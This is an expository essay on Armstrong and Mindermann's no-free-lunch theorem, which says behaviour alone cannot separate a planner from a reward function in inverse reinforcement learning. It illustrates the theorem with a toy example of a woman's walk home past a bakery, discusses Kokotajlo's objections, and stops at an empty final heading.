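# What the no-free-lunch theorem on separating planners from rewards rules out for human observers

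## Inferring what someone wants from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with inferring what an agent wants from what it does. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined the problem as recovering an agent's reward function, a numerical description of what it wants, from observed optimal behaviour. People often behave suboptimally, which makes the problem harder because what a person does depends on both what she wants and how well she pursues it.

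In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a "no free lunch" theorem, the kind of result that shows no method can work without assumptions. They showed that behaviour alone does not reveal how much of it comes from what a person wants and how much from how they pursue it. Yet people routinely judge each other's wants and mistakes, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann inferred from this that people must share assumptions they did not learn by observation. Whether this inference is right, and how useful such assumptions would be, are questions about human observers as well as algorithms.

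### Mara's walk home

In the morning, Mara plans to walk home by a street without a bakery. In the evening, she smells bread at the corner, takes the street with the bakery instead, and buys a pastry. One explanation is that she wants to eat well but plans badly, because she either didn't foresee the smell or foresaw it and couldn't stick to her plan. Another is that her wants change when she smells bread, and she plans well all day for whatever she wants at the time. Both explanations fit everything she did that day, though her friends may be confident about which is right.

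The theory of sequential decisions has precise terms for this. A *state* describes everything about the agent's situation at one moment that affects what happens next, such as Mara being at the kitchen table in the morning, or at the corner with the smell of bread in the air. An *action* is one of the options available in a state, such as settling on a route, turning left or buying a pastry. A *policy* is the rule that gives the agent's action in every state, including states that never occur. Mara's policy covers what she did that evening and what she would have done if her nose had been blocked or the bakery had been shut. A *reward function* gives each pair of state and action a number for how much the agent wants to take that action in that state.

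A *planner* p turns a reward function R into a policy, p(R). Armstrong and Mindermann put all of the agent's rationality and irrationality in the planner, so Mara's planner includes her foresight, her forgetfulness and any weakness for smells. If p(R) is exactly the observed policy π, then p and R form a *compatible pair*, and the pair is a *decomposition* of π into what the agent wants and how the agent pursues it.

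Mara's policy can be split into a planner and a reward function in at least two ways. In the bad-planning reading, her reward function assigns pastry low numbers in every state, but her planner gives way to smells. In the changing-wants reading, her planner chooses the highest reward available in each state. Her reward function assigns high numbers to deciding on the bakery-free street when she is at the kitchen table, and to heading to the bakery and buying once she smells bread. A single reward function can represent her changing wants because it can assign different numbers in different states.

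Bad planning of this sort can follow a simple rule. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an example similar to Mara's evening. An agent can buy a gym membership (reward −1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefits (30). It can also go home for 0 instead of buying or instead of exercising. The agent discounts hyperbolically, a form of impatience that behavioural researchers often find in people. In this example, a reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + t) of its size. At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the agent buys the membership. One step later, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the agent goes home. The reversal comes entirely from the planner, since the reward function stays the same throughout.

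### The usual assumptions about the planner

Someone who only wants a machine to copy Mara has little need for her true reward function. But helping her, or predicting what she will do in a town with different streets, requires knowing it, which means choosing among the pairs of planner and reward function that are compatible with her behavior. Inverse reinforcement learning algorithms make this choice by fixing the planner in advance.

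The simplest assumption is that the agent is optimal. Q(s, a) is the total reward, with later rewards discounted, that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. An optimal agent always takes an action with the highest Q. If Mara is optimal, she bought the pastry because buying it was the best thing she could do, given what she values.

The main alternative is *noisy rationality*, also known as Boltzmann rationality, under which better actions are exponentially more likely:

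P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b))

The sum runs over all actions b available in state s, and β sets how reliably the agent chooses higher-value actions. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the agent's behavior approaches optimal. For a given β, the odds between two actions depend only on the gap between their values. At β = 1, an action worth one unit more than another is about 2.7 times as likely, and one worth three units more is about 20 times as likely.

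Noisy rationality allows for mistakes, but only random ones. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that repeated mistakes in the same direction throw the inference off. If Mara buys a pastry on one evening in forty, an observer who uses the formula can attribute it to noise. If she buys one on thirty evenings in forty, the only explanation the formula allows is that she values buying more than walking on, and her morning plans start to look like noise. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, accept that the standard assumptions are misspecified for people, meaning that the assumed planner differs from the human one. They doubt that anyone will ever write a model of human planning without such error, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

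### Two older ambiguities and a third

Even when the assumption about the planner is correct, the reward function may be unidentifiable, meaning that more than one reward function fits the available data. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divided the causes into two kinds they called representational and experimental.

Representational unidentifiability is mostly a matter of units. Multiplying every number in a reward function by the same positive factor, or adding the same constant to all of them, doesn't change how an optimal agent behaves in any environment. Amin and Singh compare this to counting in dollars or in cents. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states express the same wants as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so observers don't need to tell them apart, and no observation could. Amin and Singh also include the case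 of an agent with the same reward everywhere. Any behaviour is optimal for such an agent, so no experiment can rule out that the agent being observed is indifferent.

Experimental unidentifiability arises when the observer has watched the agent in too few settings. Amin and Singh illustrate it with an agent in a small maze that always takes a shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x carries a reward, or perhaps another square, y, carries a smaller one and the agent passes through it whenever doing so makes the path no longer. Moving the walls can reveal which is true. In one rearranged maze, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, so the observer learns that y is rewarding and something about how the two rewards compare. Similarly, if the bakery street is Mara's shortest way home, her walking down it is little evidence that she wants bread. Her choice of route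 would be more informative if roadworks made that street the longer way.

Observing an agent in more environments helps because its behaviour in each one rules out some reward functions. If the agent is optimal, the action it takes must be worth at least as much as every action it passes up. Each comparison gives an inequality, and the true reward must satisfy the inequalities from all the environments. Amin and Singh showed that an experimenter who can build any environment needs surprisingly few. The experimenter first has the agent choose between pairs of states until its best and worst states are known. For each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst, and the experimenter adjusts the odds over successive experiments to estimate where the agent would be indifferent. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm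 of the number of states and of the precision required. Amin and Singh acknowledge that no real experimenter has that much power over someone's surroundings, but the result shows that this ambiguity can be resolved in principle.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves a similar result for a close relative of the noisily rational agent, one that earns a known bonus for keeping its choices random. A single environment is not enough to determine this agent's reward function. With n states and k actions, the reward function has n × k unknown numbers, but the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent facts because the action probabilities in each state must add up to one. That leaves n numbers undetermined. Two environments that differ enough determine the reward function up to an added constant.

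All of these remedies assume that the planner is known. If Mara is optimal, the action she takes is worth at least as much as the one she passes up, but this is not true if she gives way to smells. Observers who do not know which planner she has cannot assume this inequality. They also cannot calculate how likely her behaviour is under a given reward function without first assigning a probability to each planner. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore add uncertainty about the planner as a third kind of ambiguity, the kind their theorem is about.

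Watching the agent in more environments does not necessarily remove the ambiguity. Observers learn more of Mara's policy if the bakery street is closed or she has a cold. But if each new setting counts as a further batch of states, any two compatible planner-reward pairs already agree on what she does there, because a pair is compatible only if it reproduces her whole policy. The third ambiguity is also more than a matter of units. A friend who wanted to help Mara would do the same thing whether her rewards came in dollars or in cents, but would steer her away from the bakery on the bad-planning reading and leave her in peace on the other.

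### Mind-reading as inverse planning

Some cognitive scientists describe ordinary human mind-reading in nearly the same terms. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that observers carry a model of how people plan and run it backwards, from actions to goals. Their opening example is a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be acting erratically, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand. On their account observers weigh such explanations by Bayes' rule:

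P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The last factor is how plausible the goal was before the woman moved. The factor before it is the probability of her actions given the goal, and calculating it requires a planner. Baker and colleagues used noisy rationality, with a penalty for every step until the agent reaches its goal.

They tested the idea on members of the MIT subject pool, who watched a dot move through simple mazes. The instructions described the dot as a member of an intelligent alien species. In Experiment 1, 16 people saw the animation pause partway and rated how likely the alien was to be heading for each of three marked goals. In Experiment 2, 16 people saw a longer stretch of the path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In Experiment 3, 23 people watched up to four complete trips by the same alien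 and judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting place.

Baker and colleagues compared the average judgements with four models. Three were versions of inverse planning. In the first, the alien has a single fixed goal; in the second, its goal can change on the way; in the third, it may have a subgoal to visit before the final one. The fourth model was a rule of thumb that the alien wants whatever it last moved towards. The table gives each model's correlation with people's judgements, where 1 is a perfect match.

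| Model | Experiment 1: current goal | Experiment 2: earlier goal | Experiment 3: next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The best model in each experiment did very well. The rule of thumb did nearly as well in Experiment 1, mainly because all the models give similar answers on most paths, but it failed on the paths where their answers differ. When the wall had a gap and the alien walked around the wall anyway, people judged goal B less likely, since an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap. They still judged B less likely several steps later, when the latest movements fitted A and B equally well. The rule of thumb can't reproduce this because it uses only the last movement.

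The difference between the fixed-goal and changing-goal models matters for Mara's case. If the goal is fixed, a detour can only be noise, meaning poor planning. If the goal can change, the same detour can reflect a new want. Changing-goal models matched people's judgements much better in Experiments 1 and 2, so observers seem quite ready, at least in these mazes, to infer a new goal from a change of direction.

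It is less clear how far the experiments apply to the pastry example. The correlations describe the average participant, and individuals may have reasoned differently. The instructions also told people that they were watching intelligent creatures move towards goals, and all the inverse-planning models assumed a planner that is rational apart from random noise. Because none gave the alien a systematic weakness, the comparison could not show how people decide whether an action reflects a change in what someone wants or a predictable failure of planning. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may be near-optimal both at finding their way through a maze and at interpreting others who do so, and note that human action elsewhere may be much less rational.

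They also leave open where the observer's planner comes from. Observers might hold a theory that people act more or less rationally. Or they might apply their own planning process to the other person's situation, in which case they assume rationality only to the extent that their own planning is rational.

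## What the theorem proves and what it only conjectures

Baker and colleagues could infer an alien's goal from its path because they had first specified how the aliens plan. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what observers can conclude if they assume nothing about planning. They proved that behaviour then leaves the reward function completely open, and that preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out some absurd ones. They also conjectured that the explanation people would find reasonable is markedly more complex than the absurd ones, but supported this only with informal arguments. How much human observers have to assume depends largely on whether the conjecture is true.

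### Any reward function fits any policy

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows how the environment works and knows the agent's entire policy, so any remaining ambiguity can't come from a shortage of data.

Their Theorem 1 has two parts. The important part is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that

p(R) = π

The proof takes one line. For any reward function R and policy π, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives, so that p(R) = π. This p counts as a planner because a planner is any function from reward functions to policies, and a function doesn't have to depend on its input. Suppose someone claims that all Mara wants is to count lamp posts. Some planner maps that reward to what she actually does, which is to choose the quiet street in the morning and buy a pastry in the evening. The same is true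 of anything else she might do, so her behavior can't be evidence against the claim.

The other part of the theorem is that any planner that can produce π does so for some reward function. This is true by definition, but it matters for observers who fix the planner in advance. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) describes how this applies to the agent that Cao and colleagues studied, a close relative of the noisily rational agent. Any policy that gives every action some chance is that agent's policy for some reward function. If the real agent plans differently, the observer still recovers a well-defined reward function, but it may not be the real agent's own. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the observer assumed the right planner.

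Theorem 1 leaves much more ambiguity than the one free number per state that Cao and colleagues found with a known planner. When the planner is unknown, behaviour doesn't settle which of two actions the agent would rather take. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the known-planner limit to econometrics as well as machine learning.

Armstrong had made the point with a simpler agent in a blog post, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*. The agent, H, presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, then presses another until the outsider flips the switch again. The observer knows H's whole program. Perhaps H wants to press the first button and the switch overrides that desire, as coercive brain surgery might. Perhaps H wants to press the second button and the switch frees it from annoying social obligations. Or perhaps H is rational throughout and the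 switch changes which button gives it pleasure. The smell of bread could play any of the switch's roles for Mara without changing her policy.

### A world small enough to count

A simplified version of Mara's day shows how little we can learn from her policy. It has two states, with two actions in each. At the kitchen table in the morning, she decides to take the street with the bakery or the one without it. At the corner in the evening, she walks on or turns towards the bakery. This gives four possible policies. If a reward function records only which action she wants more in each state, there are also four possible reward functions.

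A planner assigns one of the four policies to each of the four reward functions, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 planners and 256 × 4 = 1,024 planner-reward pairs.

Mara settles on the bakery-free street and then turns towards the bakery. Under one of the four reward functions, she would rather take the bakery-free street and walk on. A planner is compatible with that reward function if it maps it to what she did. The planner can map each of the other three reward functions to any of four behaviours, so 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 planners are compatible. Each of the other reward functions also has 64 compatible planners, which makes 256 compatible pairs in all.

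An observer who starts by treating all 1,024 pairs as equally likely gives each reward function a probability of 256/1,024, or one in four. Learning Mara's policy rules out three quarters of the pairs, but each reward function appears in 64 of the remaining 256, so its probability is still one in four and the observer knows no more about what Mara wants than before.

The observer does learn a little about her planner. Of the 256 planners, 81 don't produce her policy for any reward function, so the observer can discard them. The planner that always outputs her policy becomes four times as likely, because it fits all four reward functions. The planner that always takes the preferred action fits only one of them, and its probability stays at 1 in 256.

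The exact tie between reward functions comes from giving all planners equal weight. By Bayes' rule, Mara's policy is evidence for one reward function over another only if the policy is more likely under that reward function, averaging over planners. With equal weights, every policy is equally likely under every reward function. An observer who gave extra weight to the planner that always takes the preferred action would lean towards the reward function that matches her actions. But the observer would have to assume this extra weight, since the tie shows that it can't be inferred from her policy.

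### What a mistaken helper can lose

Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem about a different problem to rule out the possibility that a cautious helper could do fairly well by Mara without knowing what she wants. In that problem, described in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), a machine receives a reward signal that may differ from the true reward. For example, a household robot gets a high signal from standing in the shower. The signal may be correct, or it may be corrupt, in which case baking cakes might be better. If any kind of corruption is possible, the robot cannot tell which is true.

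Everitt and colleagues measure the damage by *regret*, which is how much less true reward a policy earns than the best available policy. If V(π, R) is the total reward that policy π can expect under R, and V*(R) is the highest total that any policy can expect, then

Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R)

The no-free-lunch paper proves that for any policy the machine follows, some reward function that could be the true one gives it at least half the largest regret possible for any policy.

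The proof pairs each reward function R with −R, which turns everything Mara wants under R into something she wants to avoid. By Theorem 1, both are compatible with her behaviour. Suppose R makes the gap between the best and worst policies available to a helper as wide as possible, with the best worth 8, the worst −4 and the helper's own policy 5. The helper's regret under R is 3. Under −R, the best policy is worth 4 and the helper's is worth −5, so the regret is 9. Whatever the helper does, the two regrets add up to 12, so at least one of them is 6 or more.

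A helper can limit the larger regret to 6 by choosing a policy worth 2 under R, if one exists. A helper who maximizes R has no regret if R is right and a regret of 12 if −R is right. This explains why Armstrong and Mindermann call the potential regret near-maximal in their introduction, although the theorem guarantees only half the maximum, the amount that even the most cautious helper risks.

The bound concerns the worst case and does not establish how likely that case is. A helper with good grounds for thinking R more probable than −R could expect to do much better, but Mara's policy alone gives it no such grounds. Everitt and colleagues did not find their result surprising, since a signal that can be corrupted in any way has no real connection to the truth. They took it as a reason to state what kinds of corruption are possible. Armstrong and Mindermann also say that their theorem is unsurprising,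 because they have assumed nothing about the planner. They compare it to Hume's argument that facts about what is cannot establish what ought to be without a further assumption.

### Simplicity does not exclude the absurd explanations

People usually get around this kind of result by preferring simple hypotheses. Past data can't rule out that gravity will reverse next Tuesday, but a law with an exception for Tuesday takes longer to state. A planner that converts a love of lamp posts into a pastry habit seems similarly contrived. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong says he first thought simplicity might help here too.

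Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. A simplicity prior gives shorter programs higher starting probabilities, and in its usual form each extra bit halves the probability. Program lengths depend on the programming language, so Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claim to languages in which a few basic operations have short programs.

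They then construct three degenerate pairs, all compatible with any policy you like. The table shows what each would mean for Mara.

| Pair | Planner | Reward function | What it implies about Mara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-reward | Outputs her policy whatever the reward function | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and does what she does anyway |
| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action she takes in each state, 0 for the rest | She always wants to do exactly what she is doing |
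| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action she takes in each state, 0 for the rest | She dislikes everything she does and always picks what she dislikes most |

The greedy pair is close to the changing-wants reading of Mara's evening, so it may not look absurd at first. It becomes absurd when applied to the rest of her life, because it implies that if she locks herself out or trips on the kerb, she wanted to.

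By Proposition 7, these pairs are among the simplest of all the pairs compatible with the policy. Applying the planner in any compatible pair to its reward function gives the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. And a short program can build a degenerate pair from the policy. The reward function of the greedy pair, for instance, only has to check whether an action is the one the policy would choose.

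Suppose, for illustration, that the shortest program for Mara's policy is 1,000,000 bits long and that each of these two steps adds 100 bits. Every compatible pair must then be at least 999,900 bits long, because adding 100 bits to a shorter pair would give a program for the policy of under 1,000,000 bits. Each degenerate pair needs at most 1,000,100 bits, so it is within 200 bits of the simplest compatible pair, whichever pair that is.

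Other measures of simplicity do not obviously help. Penalising long running times counts against the greedy pair, because its planner has to run Mara's policy again for every action it compares. But the zero-reward pair runs about as fast as the policy itself, and Armstrong and Mindermann show that the greedy and anti-greedy pairs can be nearly as fast if the planner is allowed to read the reward function's code, detect that it merely encodes a policy and run that policy once. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that uses the zero-reward pair in some states and the greedy pair in others. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that such a mixture may not be the simplest pair that meets this requirement, but they see no reason to think that a reasonable pair would be simpler.

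Proposition 8 concerns a different kind of absurdity. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). If p and R are compatible with a policy, then so are −p and −R, because

−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

Adding two minus signs to a reasonable pair produces a *reversed pair*. In the bad-planning reading, Mara wants to eat well but gives in to smells. In the reversed reading, she wants pastries more than anything, plans every morning to deprive herself of them, and gets them only when the smell of bread upsets her plans. The two readings are about equally complex, but they imply opposite ways of helping her.

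### The conjecture about the reasonable pair

Neither proposition shows that a simplicity prior favours the absurd explanations. Proposition 7 places the degenerate pairs within a small distance of the minimum, but the reasonable pair might be equally close, or even be the minimum. Small differences in length matter even between pairs about a million bits long, because a prior that halves with every bit makes a pair that is 200 bits longer less likely by a factor of 2 to the power of 200. For the prior to clearly favour a degenerate pair, the reasonable pair has to be longer. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, stating in Conjecture 9 that the complexity of a reasonable pair is not close to the minimum. By "reasonable" they mean compatible with human judgements about rationality. They do not try to define this formally, since a definition would come close to solving the whole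 problem.

The paper's case for the conjecture starts from how detailed human irrationality is. In experiments on anchoring, an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes how much people will pay for something. To write down a planner that includes this bias, one would also have to know how strong it is for each person and each kind of good, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People judge such things without apparent effort, but programmers learned long ago that effortless abilities, such as recognising faces, can be very hard to write as code.

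Armstrong and Mindermann then argue that even someone who knew the whole policy would still have many choices to make. They cite the psychologist Joan Miller, who found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, whose participants disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. If two observers with the same facts about Mara can reasonably split her behaviour into planner and reward differently, a description of one split must also include information about the observer. This evidence is in some tension with the paper's other claim, that people's judgements of each other agree often enough to reveal shared assumptions.

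Finally, they point out that philosophers and economists have long looked for a rule that derives wants from behaviour. The most explicit attempt, economists' theory of revealed preference, assumes that people choose rationally. Under that assumption, a person who fails at something achievable seems to have wanted to fail. Armstrong and Mindermann take the lack of a better rule as a sign, though not a proof, that no simple one exists.

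### Kokotajlo's objection

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo accepted the construction of the degenerate pairs but thought the arguments for the conjecture were weak. He proposed a rival hypothesis, that the reasonable pair is the shortest way to generate the policy. Proposition 7 is consistent with this. Each degenerate pair has to include a description of the policy. If the shortest description applies the reasonable pair's planner to its reward function, then the degenerate pair is the reasonable pair plus some extra code, and a search through programs from shortest to longest would find the reasonable pair first.

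On this view, the detail in human irrationality does little to prove that the reasonable pair takes longer to describe than the shortest alternative. Any description of the policy will be long, because the policy comes from a large and messy brain acting in a huge variety of situations. The extra choices also prove little, because an object can contain more information than another without taking longer to describe. The phrase "20 digits of 9's" is shorter than the digits themselves, yet it also contains the spelling of "digits", which they do not.

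Kokotajlo's main comparison is with physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe by combining laws with initial conditions, much as an observer explains a policy by combining a planner with a reward function. Physics also has degenerate pairs, including one whose "law" ignores the initial conditions and outputs everything that ever happens. This pair is at most slightly longer than the shortest way of generating that history. Yet many people expect that simplicity, with enough data, would lead to the true laws, because they expect the true laws and initial conditions to be the shortest route. The lack of a simple procedure for finding laws doesn't count heavily against this, since physicists, too, rely on intuition and haven't finished. Kokotajlo concluded that if the argument about human wants works, it should work about equally well against the use of simplicity in physics. He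 did not believe his hypothesis, but he thought the paper had not ruled it out.

Armstrong agreed that the formal support for the first half of the argument is much stronger, but he rejected the comparison with physics. Physicists want to know what happens and what would have happened in other circumstances. The equivalent for Mara is knowing her policy, which already covers circumstances she never meets. Splitting that policy into wants and failings is a further step. A physicist with unlimited data and reasoning power could learn both things physicists want to know, whereas Mara's observer would still have to choose between pairs of planners and rewards. Kokotajlo answered that a physicist who knew everything that ever happens would still want the laws, in order to say what would have happened otherwise.

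Armstrong has the stronger argument here. The wrong laws would make wrong predictions about different initial conditions, which people can test in a laboratory, whereas even the wrong split of Mara's policy correctly predicts what she does in every situation. But this difference concerns how someone could check the answer. It doesn't establish which description is shorter, which was Kokotajlo's point.

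### Whether the biases add length

Armstrong's main reply was about biases. Given a reasonable pair, one can calculate how far Mara falls short of her own wants in every state, which produces a long and irregular list of mistakes. The degenerate pairs give trivial lists, with no mistakes in the zero-reward and greedy pairs and the same mistake at every step in the anti-greedy pair. Since the reasonable pair yields both the policy and the irregular list, Armstrong argued, its shortest program must be at least about as long as the shortest program that outputs both. Armstrong compared this to two compressed files. If one unpacks into a picture, and the other unpacks into the same picture plus a second complicated one, the other file should be larger, unless the second picture can be derived from the first.

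He made the same point in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, where he wrote that biases and preferences together contain more information than the full policy does. Armstrong (2021), in *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, gave the example of a person bidding for chocolate. The announcer mentions a number before each sale, and her bid moves towards it. She might have an anchoring bias, or she might have no such bias and enjoy naming numbers close to ones she has just heard. The announcer also calls milk chocolate "sweet" and dark chocolate "sour". She might prefer milk and be unaffected by the words. Or she might prefer dark, but the words push her bids towards milk, either as a bias or because she really enjoys chocolate more when it has a pleasant description. The two accounts of the numbers and the three accounts of her taste give six pairs, and all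 six produce the same bids.

Another experiment would not necessarily settle which explanation is right. Suppose the bidder could choose the announcer's number. Someone who enjoys echoing numbers would ask for a low one, so that she could echo it and bid less. Someone who knew she had an anchoring bias would ask for the number she would have bid anyway. Armstrong accepts that the two would act differently, but points out that the losing explanation can be repaired by adding another want, such as a taste for naming one's true valuation when asked. He argues that this looks contrived to us because we already assume a good deal about people, for example that they value money and know roughly how to get more of it. An observer without those assumptions might still find it simpler to suppose that people are fully rational and have odd tastes, and increasingly so as the number of experiments grew.

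The chocolate example shows that different planner-reward pairs can produce the same policy. It does not show that the reasonable pair is much more complex, because singling out one of six possibilities takes fewer than three bits. The example relies on the conjecture that full rationality is always simpler than a realistic mixture of tastes and biases.

Kokotajlo made a similar complaint about the compressed files. If the shortest description of Mara's policy already specifies her wants and her planner, then the list of her mistakes can be derived from that description with almost no added length. Counting the list as extra length assumes that his hypothesis is false. Armstrong replied that there might be a simple way to get from the policy to the biases, but that nobody has found one, which is evidence that none exists.

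Kokotajlo is right that the list of mistakes makes the reasonable pair longer only if the policy has a shorter description that leaves the mistakes out, and the two disagree about whether it has one. The failure to find a simple route is also weak evidence, since nobody has a complete human policy to start from. Still, little supports Kokotajlo's hypothesis except that it has not been refuted. He expected that a mature theory of the brain would probably divide behaviour into many components, leaving people to argue about which ones to count as wants. If so, the shortest description of Mara would go through those components, and describing the reasonable pair would take additional information to sort them. That makes the conjecture plausible, though nobody knows how much information the sorting would take.

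### If the reasonable pair is the simplest

Even if Kokotajlo's hypothesis is true, Theorem 1 and the regret bound still hold, because neither depends on simplicity. Observers who treat all planners alike would still learn nothing from Mara's policy about what she wants.

Proposition 7 also remains true, but it would matter much less, because the degenerate pairs would be longer than the reasonable pair by the length of the wrapper. If the wrapper took 30 bits, the usual simplicity prior would favour the reasonable pair over each of them by about a billion to one. If it took two bits, the odds would be only four to one. Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that a simplicity prior would support degenerate explanations would no longer follow.

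The reversed pair is harder to rule out. Kokotajlo objected that if reversal were a problem for simplicity here, it would be a problem everywhere, since any theory has a version with two added changes that cancel out. He also distinguished similar complexity from equal complexity. A theory with the extra changes is a little longer than the theory without them, so a search for the shortest theory would find the plain version first.

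But the reversed pair needn't include an extra step to do the reversing. A program that picks the lowest number is no longer than one that picks the highest, and engineers often describe a machine as minimising costs rather than maximising rewards. The reversed account of Mara can likewise give high numbers to what she avoids and have her planner choose low ones. One version may still be a few bits shorter, depending on the language, but nothing ensures that it's the right one.

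In physics this would be harmless. If everyone swapped the names of positive and negative charge, the theory would make the same predictions and engineers would build the same machines. But a person trying to help Mara acts only on the reward function from the pair, and will work against her if its sign is wrong.

Observers can settle the sign with one modest assumption, that people tend to pursue what they want rather than avoid it. Armstrong told Kokotajlo that he was not too worried about the degenerate pairs specifically, because two bits of information would exclude them. He worried that other pairs, almost as degenerate, would take their place, and that by the time observers had excluded all of those, they would have specified the reasonable pair by hand. This would happen if the conjecture is true and many bad explanations are shorter than the reasonable one, but if the reasonable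 pair is the shortest, there are no shorter ones to exclude.

If Kokotajlo's hypothesis is right, Mara's friends would need only a preference for short explanations and an assumption about the sign. They could apply the preference only roughly, since no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Armstrong and Mindermann would still be right that her friends need assumptions her policy can't supply, but they would need so few that it wouldn't be surprising if they all shared them. If the conjecture is true, her friends need a large amount of detailed information about how people fail to get what they want, and it is much less obvious why they would all have the same information.

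## What stays uncertain once the planner is restricted

Mara's friends would never consider a planner that produces a pastry habit from a reward for lamp posts. Their *planner class*, the set of planners they treat as possible, is far smaller than the set of all functions from reward functions to policies. What they can learn about her wants depends on which planners are in that class.

A reward function R remains possible after the friends have seen Mara's policy π if at least one planner p in their class gives p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof relies on a planner that ignores the reward function, but excluding only that planner would achieve very little. In the two-state version of Mara's day, 64 planners turn any given reward function into what she did. Excluding one leaves 63, and any of them is enough to keep the reward function possible.

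Two opposite reward functions can both remain possible even when the planner is much more tightly restricted. If the class of allowed planners contains the reverse of every planner in it, both reward functions remain possible and the regret argument still applies. Even a class of two planners can therefore leave a helper unsure whether to help Mara get what she seems to want or to keep her away from it.

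### Counting with fewer planners

In the two-state world, Mara chooses the street without a bakery while she is at the kitchen table, but turns towards the bakery when she reaches the corner. With no restriction on planners, all four reward functions remain possible. The table shows how many remain under each of three restrictions.

| Planner class | Planners | Planner-reward pairs | Compatible pairs | Reward functions left |
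|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rational planner and its reverse | 2 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Planners that err in at most one state | 81 | 324 | 81 | 3 |
| One known planner that always errs at the corner | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The rational planner takes the preferred action in both states, and its reverse takes the other action in both. If the friends allow only these two planners, either Mara wants what she does on both occasions, or she wants the opposite on both.

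Suppose instead that the friends think Mara makes at most one mistake. For each reward function, the planner can output the policy with no mistake, the one with a mistake at the table or the one with a mistake at the corner, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 planners. Three reward functions remain, each with 27 compatible planners. Mara may have wanted to avoid the bakery in the morning and wanted pastry in the evening, with no mistake. She may have wanted to avoid the bakery all day and made a mistake at the corner. Or she may have wanted pastry all day, and her mistake was the strict plan she made at breakfast. The friends can rule out only the reward function under which she was wrong both times. Acting on that one would do the most harm, but their original disagreement is still unresolved.

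Observers can be left with a single reward function under either of two planners. If Mara always errs at the corner and never at the table, she wanted to avoid the bakery all day. If she never errs, her wants changed. Each conclusion is certain given its planner, but her behaviour fits both planners equally well.

Even knowing the planner does not always let an observer identify the reward function. If Mara's planner made her turn towards the smell of bread whatever she wanted, an observer who knew this still could not tell which of the two possible evening preferences she had. Knowing the planner is enough in every case only if it turns each reward function into a different policy, as just 24 of the 256 planners do.

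How much the remaining uncertainty matters depends on what the observer plans to do. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing whatever has the smallest worst-case loss across all the reward functions that remain possible. Suppose a helper can make both of Mara's choices for her, and each choice against her wants counts as a loss of 1. If she makes at most one mistake, the helper should copy her, because the loss is then at most 1, while under every other policy it could be 2. If she is either rational or reversed, copying her could lead to a loss of 2. The helper would do better to take the bakery-free street and walk on, which gives a loss of exactly 1 in both cases, although this policy is not optimal under either remaining reward function. Lazzati and Metelli similarly found that, in general, the safest reward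 function for an observer to settle on may be one that the evidence has ruled out.

Real mistakes also vary in size, so a more realistic restriction limits how much reward an agent loses by planning badly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) studies observers who watch several imperfect agents and know this limit for each one. The observer discards every reward function under which some agent would lose more than its limit. Adding agents can only shrink the set of reward functions that remain. If the agents' behaviour is varied enough, this set can come close to the one a perfect agent's behaviour would leave, even when none of the agents is nearly perfect. A reward function that gives everything the same reward always remains, because no agent can lose anything under it.

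This method needs correct limits. An observer who assumes that Mara's mistakes reduce her reward by at most 1, when they reduce it by 4, will discard her true reward function. The method also needs agents who want the same things, and Mara's friends may not know anyone who wants exactly what she does.

### Impatience or a change in wants

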